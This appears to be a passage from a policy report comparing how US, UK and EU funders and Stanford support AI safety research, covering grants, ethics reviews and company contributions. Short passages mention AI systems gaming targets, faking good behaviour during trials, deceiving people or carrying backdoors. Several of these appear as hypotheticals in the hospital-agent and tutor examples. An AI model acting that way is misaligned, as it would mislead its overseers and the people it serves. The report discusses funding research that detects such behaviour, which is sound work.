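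### What Congress would fund

AI Forge depends on agencies choosing to continue it. A law could make the commitment last longer, and NSF already has a general mandate under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In a document for a January 2026 hearing on the Action Plan, the House Science Committee (2026) describes the duties the act gave NSF and other science agencies. The act directs NSF to fund AI research, including fields that contribute to "trustworthy" AI, but, like the 2003 nanotechnology act, it sets no minimum funding for those fields.

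The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add a great deal of law on AI without changing this. It is a discussion draft, meaning that its sponsors circulated the text for comment before formally introducing it, and neither chamber can pass it in that form. The most relevant provisions appear in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*:

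| Who would act | What the draft provides | Money for safety research at universities |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Scholarships, school teaching materials, up to eight centres at community and technical colleges, grants for institutions outside the top 100 in federal research spending, a forecasting prize | None required |
| CAISI | Voluntary security standards, tests of AI systems, licences for private auditors; $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | None required |
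| White House science office | Prizes in several fields, including interpretability, chip design and border security | Possible, for winners |
| National AI Research Resource | Shared data and computing power for researchers | Possible, in the form of computing time |

None of these provisions requires NSF to fund AI safety research. NSF's part of the draft is mostly about education. Its grants for smaller research institutions could equally pay for a safety project or the professor's image software.

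CAISI would get far more money, at $100 million a year, which is ten times what the US AI Safety Institute had in 2024. The center could also charge fees to auditors and large AI companies. Some of its testing would count as safety research, but it would do that work for its own purposes, and universities would not be entitled to any of the money. The $100 million is also only an authorised maximum. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law, and it often provides less.

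The draft could increase demand for safety research in another way. AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their safety plans reduce catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Auditors need reliable tests to do that well, and for many of the risks none exist yet. Companies and auditors would have a reason to pay for better tests. But they would care most about tests that satisfy the regulator, and might leave the harder scientific questions to universities that have no new money to answer them.

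The draft already amends the 2020 act to create the prizes, so its sponsors could easily add a sentence requiring NSF to spend a minimum amount on safety research. They would then have to define "safety research". The draft defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" for regulating companies, but research grants would need a different definition because a researcher may study a failure that is neither catastrophic nor yet an incident.

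### Who decides what "safety" means

The value of a mandate to fund AI safety depends on how the government defines safety, and critics can point out that governments change their definitions. If safety became a standard part of public funding, each new administration could redefine it to cover whatever research it preferred.

Recent American history gives this objection some support. In March 2025, Wired reported that the federal measurement institute, NIST, had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the research agreement for organisations that worked with the US AI Safety Institute. In the new version, NIST asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". A few months later the administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. GovSignals now lists the institute as the Center for Advancing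 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In the Action Plan, which recommended the research behind AI Forge, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

The 2025 agreement was for partners of one institute, so the edit doesn't show that anyone lost a grant. NSF's announcement of AI Forge doesn't contain the word "safety" either, but nearly everything in its three research areas is safety research by the definition given at the start. Technical work on control and interpretability continued after the change of government, under a new name and in a new programme.

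Work on fairness did less well. Bengio and colleagues include reducing bias among the problems their third of the budget should fund. An administration that accepted their proposal in 2025 could have kept the word "bias" and spent the money on making chatbots more even-handed about politics. A later administration could switch back. Researchers would have to rewrite their grant proposals each time or leave the subject, which would make it hard for the field to train people.

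The grant rules that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 would also allow political control over individual projects, even after they had started. For example, if a team had two years left on a study of how chatbots shift voters' opinions, a new appointee could decide that the study was about politics rather than safety and stop the payments. NSF has dropped its plan to adopt the rules for now, so this is a risk rather than its current practice.

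Politicians can influence any public research budget, but a safety mandate makes their influence more valuable. In Future CoRe, applicants pick the subjects, and no large sum depends on the meaning of one word. If NSF reserved a third of its 2027 AI request for safety research, the definition of "safety" would determine what $218.4 million could fund.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that Congress should put the definition in the law. An agency can quickly edit an agreement or a web page, but changing a statute requires a vote in both chambers and usually the president's signature. The genome law is an encouraging precedent, since its 5% share has survived under presidents of both parties.

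A statutory definition of safety research has to be broad enough to last. If Congress had copied AI Forge's original list of challenges into law, the text would have been out of date by the second round. Congress would do better to name the research's broad purposes and let scientists choose the topics. But a broad definition leaves officials some discretion, and unless Congress also required them to cover civilian uses, they could legally fund only military robustness for four years.

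A definition alone also wouldn't stop an appointee from blocking a project, since a proposal can meet the definition and still be rejected. The definition works better when combined with a minimum amount of funding. An official who rejected the study of voters would then have to spend the money on another project that fits the legal definition, not on chip design. If NSF also had to publish a list of the projects it counted, Congress and outside researchers could see which kinds of safety work had disappeared after an election.

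## The United Kingdom's Alignment Project and its general AI grants

A week after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the British government announced the Alignment Project, a grant programme for much of the same research. Like AI Forge, it is a dedicated programme, but universities, non-profits and companies in any country can apply. AISI runs it, and other governments, philanthropists and AI companies help fund it. Britain spends far more on general AI research through UKRI, which has made no comparable commitment to safety.

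### How the Alignment Project works

The fund began with just over £15 million. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and a new total of £27 million. The winners come from eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to.

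OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other contributors include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Schmidt Sciences, UKRI, and the Australian and Canadian safety institutes. Neither announcement gives the amounts that they or AISI contributed. At the launch, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, said AWS was contributing up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and the Canadian institute up to $1 million for research in Canada.

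Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares the project's original funding with other funders' spending. It was more than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, but only about a quarter of the £59 million that another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had put into its Safeguarded AI programme.

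To qualify, a project has to address one of two questions in AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. This requirement is narrower than the definition of safety research given at the start, and would probably exclude a project to fix medical software that misses unusual tumours.

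AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out a faster process than NSF's. Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words each on the problem and on what they would deliver. AISI scored these for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to do the work. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped turn the idea into a full proposal. This could help a mathematician or economist who had a good idea but no experience of AI safety, and AISI said it wanted such applicants. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment. AISI planned to notify applicants by 19 November 2025, less than four months after the launch, but it didn't announce the winners until February.

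Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. Unlike a large university, a small non-profit may struggle to cover a month's salaries while it waits, so AISI will consider paying in advance in exceptional cases.

More than 800 teams applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%, close to what NSF expects for its research proposals in 2027. These applications are better evidence of interest than the responses to DARPA's notice, because applicants had to propose a particular project and justify its cost. They don't show that the field could use any amount of money well. Funding all 101 shortlisted projects at the average grant size would have cost about £45 million. Some of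 the other 700 may have deserved money too, but AISI judged them weaker based on a short form that took little effort to write.

### What the grants pay for

The projects come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. AISI describes three of them in some detail.

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks the source and reliability of information on the web, so that the system can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to copy bad behaviour from human writing. Another part pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue a hidden goal. However, the messages may not reflect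 what the components actually compute, and reading them will only help if they do.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour. They and their colleagues will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences, and what changes when designers choose what it remembers. Designers can make an AI system forget a conversation, which nobody can do to a human employee. An inspector could, for instance, question a system, erase its memory, ask the same questions again and check whether the answers match.

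At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust the numbers inside a model during training. Many sets of numbers can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which set today's optimisers will produce. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca have developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it on larger models and try to steer training away from simple solutions that are misaligned.

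The Stanford team will also test whether a change to the design of the models makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, companies could use the change to build more capable AI, whether or not it improves safety. AISI's guidance has no equivalent of NSF's exclusion for such projects, and it includes an offer of private investment to help applicants commercialise their results. The public-good argument is weaker for work that investors would pay for anyway. Still, a strict exclusion might have prevented AISI from funding a project whose main aim is to make training predictable.

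It is too early to judge the results. Each team's final report to AISI is due when its project ends, and by October 2026 the first projects had been public for only eight months.

### The second round and AISI's budget

In February 2026, AISI and DSIT both promised a second round that summer. But by August, AISI said on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It also said there that the first round had awarded over £27 million. That would be the whole fund, so a second round would have needed new money. Anyone who had spent the spring preparing an application had to look elsewhere. A reserved share would at least have given them a budget to compete for.

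AISI itself is well funded. A column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, says the government gave it £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget is about £66 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, which the Chancellor confirmed in his Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the increase followed months of growing concern about AI safety after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing.

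The Treasury says the £120 million is for testing and research, and mentions new technical standards. It doesn't say how many years the money covers or how much will go to outside researchers. Past spending suggests that most of it will stay inside AISI, which employs over 100 technical staff. Besides the Alignment Project, AISI's *Grants* lists 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as hospitals and power grids, and a Challenge Fund that pays up to £200,000 per project. The government set the fund's budget at £5 million. Even if AISI had spent that and the Alignment Project's original £15 million in a single year, the total would have been less than a third of £66 million. Counting AISI's whole budget as public funding for university safety research would therefore greatly overstate that funding.

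### Safety in UKRI's AI strategy

A British computer scientist with an idea for an AI project is more likely to apply to UKRI than to the Alignment Project. In February 2026, UKRI published its first AI strategy and committed a record £1.6 billion to AI over four years. One of the strategy's six priorities is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI", under which UKRI promises to support technical research on safety, assurance, explainability and reducing bias. The strategy sets no minimum share or sum for this work. A third of the £1.6 billion would be about £133 million a year, nearly five times the Alignment Project's entire fund.

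In the strategy, UKRI promises to help the projects it funds develop AI responsibly, with tools and training that are "mandated where appropriate". This is the closest the strategy comes to a grant condition, but UKRI doesn't explain when a mandate would be appropriate. The result could range from a serious requirement for every AI grant to an online course for a few of them. UKRI said it would follow the strategy with a delivery plan, which would be the natural place to specify this.

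UKRI can also direct money to safety by choosing the subject of a competition. In August 2026 it opened *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a £12.05 million call for speculative research on making future AI systems explainable. The call is worth nearly half as much as the Alignment Project and can fund 20 projects or more, with awards capped at £602,500. Some of this may not be safety research, since a bank might want an explainable model only to tell customers why it refused them a loan. But methods that show how a model reached its answer also help people notice when it is misbehaving.

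### The Fundamental AI Research Lab

The first major investment under the strategy was for fundamental AI research instead. In early 2026, UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council invited universities to bid for a new laboratory with up to £40 million over six years. The council set no research priorities in the call, UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, beyond novel, fundamental AI development, but it wanted work that companies weren't pursuing because it was too early-stage or too risky. People who want public money for safety research also argue that companies neglect it, so neglect alone can't show that safety should come first.

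The call set aside no funding for safety and had no separate safety criterion. Applicants did have 500 words on ethics and responsible research, in which to describe the wider effects of their work and how they would limit harm, including misuse and accidents. Those who saw no such issues could explain why. This answer was a secondary criterion, below the research vision and the quality of the team. The council also expected the winner to consider bias, privacy and security where appropriate.

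Other conditions in the call were more specific. The lab had to pay for at least one staff member responsible for equality, diversity and inclusion, and train at least ten doctoral students. The council could also have required a staff member responsible for safety.

In June 2026, UKRI announced that it would fund two labs instead of one and raised the total to as much as £60 million. University College London leads SOFAIR, which will design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. Oxford leads BOLD, which will look for ways for AI to learn without huge central computing facilities. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* emphasises cost, reliability and ease of use.

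By the definitions used here, most of this is capability research, though some of it could also improve safety. SOFAIR's director, David Barber, complains that current systems often answer questions inaccurately, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* describes BOLD's goal as systems that "operate safely and effectively in the real world". UKRI announced no minimum for safety work at either lab, but it could still ask for one before releasing more money. Each lab receives about £8 million at first, and UKRI will release up to £44 million more after an assessment in autumn 2026.

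### Whether universities need the newest models

Besides cash, the Alignment Project can give its grantees cloud computing, credits for using companies' models over the internet, and advice from AISI's researchers. This support addresses a common objection to university safety grants, that academics can't do useful work without advanced models and a lot of computing power, though how fully depends on the research.

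| Type of research | What it needs | What the Alignment Project offers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic or mathematical theory | Mainly salaries | Cash |
| Testing a new training method | Computing power | Cloud credits |
| Testing how a released chatbot behaves | Use of the model | Credits for companies' models |
| Mechanistic interpretability | The numbers inside a model | Cloud credits, which are enough only for models whose developers publish those numbers |
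| Testing a model before release | The company's permission | No promise of access |

The objection is wrong about theory, and OpenAI largely agrees. When it announced its contribution, OpenAI said that AI companies were uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and large-scale computing, but that it wanted outsiders to explore ideas that would matter even if today's main methods stopped improving. This division of labour suits OpenAI, since it would leave most of the study of its newest models to the company itself. OpenAI's argument is still a good reason to fund mathematicians and economists.

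The Alignment Project's computing budget is useful for experiments but small. If the 60 projects shared AWS's £5 million equally, each would get about £83,000 in credits. The government has promised the two UKRI labs computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. The original call guaranteed one lab two million GPU hours a year, equivalent to about 230 chips running constantly. UKRI also plans to spend up to £250 million to expand the AI Research Resource, which provides computing power to British researchers in general. A safety researcher in Britain may therefore get more computing power from general funding than from the safety programme.

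Money can't fully solve researchers' lack of access to models. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet usually sees its answers but not the numbers inside it. Researchers who need those numbers have to work with open-weight models, whose developers publish them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. But the best open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

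AISI's staff have priority access to top models, but AISI doesn't promise grantees the same. If confidentiality rules allow, an AISI mentor who has tested a new model might be able to warn a team that its method is unlikely to work on that model. The team couldn't check this itself, because the Alignment Project doesn't provide the pre-release access that O'Brien and colleagues recommended.

### Whether company money compromises independence

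OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to the Alignment Project, and AISI tests the most powerful AI models before release. Researchers might avoid proposing work that could embarrass a contributor, or the fund might reject it.

OpenAI says its money doesn't "influence the existing process" for selecting projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant, and AISI oversees the programme through its usual procedure. AISI also planned to choose the winners in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution. If AISI roughly kept to that timetable, OpenAI had little opportunity to influence the choice, and its money mainly let AISI fund more of the proposals it already liked. OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects at the average grant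 size.

The written rules are looser than OpenAI's promise. They allow every funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. Funders other than AISI may also set different terms for their grants, according to AISI's *How to apply*. By comparison, NSF's philanthropic partners could observe its reviews but had no say in the decisions. Some funders have good reasons to want their own criteria. The Canadian institute's money was for Canadian research, for example, so somebody had to check where applicants worked. But a company could use the same rule to score a study of its own products low. AISI could prevent this by letting companies choose a broad topic to support but not score individual projects.

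Some of the programme's seven listed expert advisers also have ties to AI companies or grantees. They include Zico Kolter, whom Transformer identifies as a member of OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. Another adviser is Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation LawZero won a grant. AISI describes the advisers as guiding the programme's research direction, not as choosing projects, so these ties aren't evidence of favouritism. The field is also so small that experts with no connection to any company or applicant would be difficult to find. But the application guidance contains no rule about proposals from advisers' own organisations, and AISI could easily add one.

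Companies would still influence public research if a safety fund refused their money. The government chose Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, to chair the review panel for the Fundamental AI Research Lab, as Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* reports. UKRI also expected the lab to attract substantial money or resources from industry and other partners. Conflicts of interest are a problem across AI research, so a safety fund that accepts company money needs the same conflict-of-interest rules as any other research fund.

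The size of companies' contributions also matters. If OpenAI withdrew from the Alignment Project, nearly four fifths of the fund would remain. The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, could be much more dependent on companies. It will receive £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but replacing them at full price could use up the lab's entire public budget.

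## Horizon Europe's questions on AI risk and misuse in every proposal

UKRI promised to make some training in responsible AI mandatory but did not explain who would have to take it. The European Union has a more definite rule. As a grant condition, everyone who applies to Horizon Europe must state whether their project involves AI, and those who answer yes must explain what ethical problems it could cause and how they will deal with them. This applies to a botanist who uses AI to sort photographs of leaves as well as to a team that builds a new model. The European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025) puts the programme's budget at around €95.5 billion for 2021–2027.

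### What applicants have to answer

A Horizon Europe proposal has two main parts. Part A is an online form, and Part B describes the research. In Part A's section on ethics and security, applicants answer yes or no to questions on subjects from animal experiments to personal data. The European Society of Endocrinology's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the AI question: "Does this activity involve the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence?"

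Applicants who tick yes write an ethics self-assessment. They have two boxes of up to 5,000 characters (about 800 words) each, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026). They can put more in an annex, but the boxes have to cover every ethical issue in the project, so AI may get only a paragraph or two.

Suppose a university, a hospital and a software company from three countries want to build an AI agent that runs a hospital's deliveries. It would predict what each ward needs, order supplies, send porters to deliver them, and decide which ward gets scarce supplies first. The table shows the main points the team would have to cover and answers it might give. The points are based on the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021).

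| Subject | What the Commission wants to know | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How people will learn that they are dealing with AI, what its limits are and how it reaches decisions | Staff see a short reason next to every delivery plan |
| Bias | How the team will avoid bias in the data and the algorithm | The team will check whether wards with older patients wait longer |
| Human oversight | How people will keep meaningful control of the most important decisions | A senior nurse must approve any plan that rations a drug |
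| Wider harm | Why the project needs this technology, and how the team will limit harm to society or the environment | The team will study how the agent changes porters' jobs |
| Misuse | Whether the results could cause harm if someone changed them or used them for another purpose | The team will publish its methods but not the hospital's delivery routes |

The Commission accepts several kinds of human oversight. A person can approve each decision, watch the system and step in when necessary, or keep overall control over when and how the hospital uses it. This matters for an agent that plans hundreds of deliveries a day, because a nurse who had to approve every one would soon stop reading them. The team may also have to supply a risk assessment that covers the agent's development, its use and the period afterwards. If the team can't identify the risks yet, it may instead describe how it will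 look for them.

Two groups check for misuse. Fernandez-Ranada (2026), in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a set of Commission briefing slides, explains that a security screening covers results that could help criminals, terrorists or makers of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ethics experts consider other misuse, such as surveillance that restricts civil liberties. The hospital project could raise both issues, because thieves could use the delivery plans to find out when porters move opioids, and managers could use the same records to track every porter. The Commission suggests remedies including staff training, dummy data, publishing only part of the results, and an independent ethics adviser.

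### Robustness since 2025

Until recently, applicants also had to show in Part B that their AI was technically robust. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), a briefing for scientists who review proposals, defines robustness to include resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The hospital team would have had to explain what the agent does when the stock records are wrong or someone sends it false orders, and how porters would work if it failed completely. Reviewers judged the answer as part of excellence, one of the three criteria they score.

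The Commission dropped this requirement from the 2025 calls onwards to simplify applications. Applicants now have to demonstrate robustness, and reviewers assess it, only if the call topic specifically requires it. FFG's *Horizon Europe Calls 2025*, a factsheet from the Austrian research funding agency, confirms that the ethics questions in Part A stayed. The same change applies to the EU's postdoctoral fellowships. *PF* (2025), a post on a blog about those fellowships, advises applicants to describe their AI as they would any other key method, so reviewers can presumably still object to a method that looks unreliable.

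The calls for 2026 and 2027 kept the simpler rule. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* reports no change to the excellence criterion and no new question about AI. Most of the changes concern budget tables and the section on impact. In December 2025 the Commission cut the standard length of a research proposal from 45 pages to 40, according to Ufuk Avrupa (2025), a Turkish website about the programme. Applicants therefore have less room to describe a fallback plan, which the Commission does not ask for.

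The case for dropping the requirement was reasonable. A historian who uses ordinary software to transcribe old letters probably gained little from writing about its resilience to attack. But the new rule relies on the officials who write each topic to foresee where robustness will matter. The hospital team might apply under a topic on making health care more efficient, written by officials who never imagined that anyone would propose an AI agent. The Commission could avoid this by requiring the section for any project whose AI will make decisions that affect people's health or safety, whatever the topic.

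The change also left the Commission's instructions inconsistent. In its 2021 guide to the self-assessment, the Commission still tells applicants they "must demonstrate" the technical robustness and safety of their AI. Fernandez-Ranada's slides and the Ljubljana guide, both from spring 2026, still refer applicants to that edition. The hospital team would therefore be wise to describe its fallback plan in Part A, even though a team that read only the form might think human rights and values were the only concern.

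The guide is out of date in other ways. The Commission wrote it more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and it describes the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, as a proposal awaiting adoption. Its examples of AI that influences people's decisions are recommendation systems, predictive algorithms and tools for diagnosing disease. Its questions about human control still make sense for an AI agent that places orders by itself, but the guide gives applicants little help in answering them.

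### Who checks the answers

The scientific reviewers score the hospital proposal first. The Commission tells them they don't need to comment on ethics, because successful proposals go through a separate ethics review. The quality of the team's answer about human oversight therefore doesn't affect its score, and the answer only has to be good enough to pass the ethics review. In NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, by contrast, reviewers judged each safety plan along with the science, so teams had a reason to write a better plan than their competitors.

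If the proposal scores well enough for funding, ethics experts screen it. They read the whole proposal as well as the self-assessment, so they can find risks that the team missed or left out. They can clear the project, or note the issues and leave the team to handle them under existing law. They can also require an independent adviser or a later inspection. Projects with serious or complex issues get a full assessment before anyone signs the grant. The University of Ljubljana lists AI that involves "human-machine cooperation" as an example of such an issue, so the hospital team should expect a full assessment.

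At least four outside experts carry out the assessment, which can end in several ways:

| Result | What it would mean for the hospital project |
|---|---|
| Clearance | The team can sign the grant with no extra duties |
| Conditional clearance | The grant includes specific duties, such as reporting on bias tests before the agent runs on a real ward |
| Request for information | The team must send something that was missing, such as a hospital committee's approval |
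| Second assessment | The experts could not write requirements that would make the project acceptable, and look at it again |
| Refusal, possible only after a second assessment | The EU does not fund the project |

Fernandez-Ranada doesn't say how many projects receive each of these results, so his slides don't show how strict the experts are in practice. He does say that second assessments are for exceptional cases, which suggests that the Commission expects refusals to be rare. A low refusal rate could mean that applicants drop their riskiest ideas before applying or that experts approve nearly everything, and it would be hard to tell which.

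Once the team signs the grant, its self-assessment becomes part of the contract, and the Commission can check, review or audit whether the team keeps its promises. If the hospital team promised that a nurse would approve every plan to ration a drug, it couldn't quietly drop that step because nurses found it slow. The team must also tell the Commission about any substantial new ethical issue, for example if the agent starts to favour wards whose staff complain most.

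The experts can refuse a project, so the procedure is partly a hazard review. Funders have developed this kind of review further for dangerous biology. The EU's version covers far more projects, but its questions are general. An expert in patient privacy might spot every problem with the hospital's data and still not know how the agent could go wrong. The Commission could reduce this risk by making sure at least one of the four experts has built or tested similar systems.

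### The civilian-only rule

Horizon Europe projects must focus exclusively on civilian uses. The rule concerns a project's purpose, so the hospital agent would presumably qualify even though an army could use similar software to supply its own clinics, but a proposal to build the agent for an army would not. The EU funds military research separately, through the European Defence Fund. Applicants to that fund use the same self-assessment guide but answer extra questions about weapons, such as how people will keep meaningful control and whether AI could make a weapon indiscriminate. The fund's rules also prohibit developing lethal autonomous weapons that leave people no meaningful control over whom they attack.

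AI Forge leaves out some civilian problems, while Horizon Europe leaves out some military ones. Researchers funded by Horizon Europe can study how to stop an AI system from failing in a hospital or a bank, but they can't design the work around an air force's needs, even if the air force has the more dangerous system.

This could change on 1 January 2028, when the European Commission's proposed rules for the next Horizon Europe would take effect. People are still debating whether the new programme should admit dual-use research. "Dual-use" here means research with both civilian and military uses, which is narrower than the meaning used so far.

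AI safety is a fairly good example for those who want the programme to admit research with military uses. A method that detects when an agent is acting on false data could protect both a hospital and a military supply depot, and paying two separate programmes to develop it would be wasteful. But some academics refuse to do military work and might avoid a programme in which their partners have military aims. Military partners might also want to keep results secret, which would weaken one of the main reasons for paying universities to do safety research.

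Admitting dual-use projects would also complicate the ethics questions. Applicants currently have to consider whether anyone could use their results for unintended purposes. In a dual-use project, military use might be one of the intended purposes, so that question would not cover it. The Commission would probably have to ask Horizon Europe applicants some of the defence fund's questions about weapons and human control.

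### What the condition doesn't pay for

The ethics questions can make a project safer, but they mostly lead teams to use safety methods that already exist. Fernandez-Ranada, for instance, recommends counterfactual evaluation as a check for bias. The hospital team could change the ages in a ward's patient records, leave everything else the same, and see whether the agent delivers supplies later as a result. This takes little work and is useful, and it is close to what Brundage and Bryson wanted when they argued for safety work inside technical projects. But the team would be applying a known test, so other researchers would learn little from it about how to make AI safe.

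Some risks have no good test yet. The agent might learn to meet its targets by marking deliveries as complete before they arrive, or it might behave well only during the trial. An honest team could write that it would watch for such behaviour, and the experts might reasonably accept that answer, but someone else would still have to fund research on better ways to detect it.

The European Commission does fund some of this research by naming it as a topic in its calls. Its 2026 call, *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)*, funds work on models that resist manipulation and on ways to detect poisoned training data and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). A 2025 call, described in CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, was for better ways to test what general-purpose models can do and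 what dangers they pose.

Interest in such topics seems high. A 2024 call on explainable and robust AI appears to have attracted 131 proposals, according to DevelopmentAid's *Horizon Europe (2021–2027)*, a listing of EU calls. This is only a count of applications, and some teams may have relabelled other work to fit.

Each of these calls works like a small dedicated programme, and the Commission can leave the subject out of the next round. SecureAI also focuses on attackers, so a project on agents that cheat to meet their targets might not fit. The 2026–27 work programme includes a separate group of AI calls that cut across its usual subjects, and the Commission could reserve part of that money for safety. Even one thousandth of Horizon Europe's budget would be about €13.6 million a year, somewhat more than NSF planned to spend each year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

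## Requiring a statement of risks with each computing grant

Every Horizon Europe applicant gets the AI question, but the Commission's slides don't show how often the answers change a project. Stanford University has attached a similar condition to some of its AI grants since 2020. That condition covers far fewer proposals, but the people who run it have published what happened to the first proposals.

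The founders of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) wanted to fill a gap in American research rules. Universities have institutional review boards to protect the people who take part in studies. But according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, under federal rules the boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. If a team tested a stress sensor on office workers, the board would check that the workers had consented, but not whether employers might later use the sensor to spy on their staff. Many AI projects have no human subjects, so the boards often don't review them.

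### How Stanford's review works

The ESR began with grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds a few large projects and many small "seed" projects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the steps:

1. Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal, usually about a page for a seed grant. They describe the main risks to society, the principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce them, and what they will do in this project.
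2. HAI reviews the proposals on merit and forwards the ones it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. One knows the general field and the other brings a different perspective, such as history or philosophy. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects.
4. The panel either clears a project or asks the applicants to respond. The discussion continues by email or in a meeting.
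5. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the two sides can't agree, HAI's leaders decide.

A team that proposed a stress sensor for workplaces had to go through the fourth step. In its statement, the team mentioned oppressive employers and repressive governments but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and another exchange, the researchers agreed to explain their privacy protections, and why those protections mattered, in every paper from the project. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because a company that copies the sensor can ignore that part of the paper.

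The panel did better with a project on AI tutors. It noticed that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might learn to focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out. The software would then meet its target in a way its designers didn't intend, which is a standard problem in AI safety. The researchers said that studying this was already one of their goals, and promised to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project.

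### What changed in the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 seed proposals, and eventually supported every project.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the seed projects and got replies from 23 of the 35. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose projects the panel had cleared at once would do so only if required. Overall, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. With so few replies, the margin of error puts that share anywhere from 37% to 77%.

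Being "influenced" by the review often did not mean changing the research plan. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something concrete they had changed, and one of these four was considering making privacy the main research question. Six others expected the review to affect their work later, and five saw no effect on their design. The last thought the panel's comments could have changed the project if the team hadn't already collected its data.

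The survey can't show how much of this the review caused. It had no comparison group of similar applicants who skipped the review, and nobody recorded the respondents' attitudes beforehand, so some might have made the same changes anyway. A few had applied partly because of the review, and the researchers who didn't reply may have liked it less. Respondents may also have been polite about a process run by colleagues at their own university. Even changes that researchers report honestly may not make their projects safer. Stanford could get better evidence by randomly choosing half of the proposals for review, then asking outside experts to compare the final plans without knowing which had been reviewed.

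The panel's written comments don't depend on what applicants thought of the process. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had left out. This is good evidence that a second reader notices more risks, though it doesn't show how many of the additional risks were serious.

The ESR has since grown. In a letter to NSF, Stanford HAI (2024) counted over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised from the examples in the one-page statement form that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the ESR, which began to develop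 its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried a similar requirement in 2020, but for finished papers. Authors had to include a statement on the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Reviewers could refer a paper to ethics experts, but the statements didn't have to meet any standard of quality.

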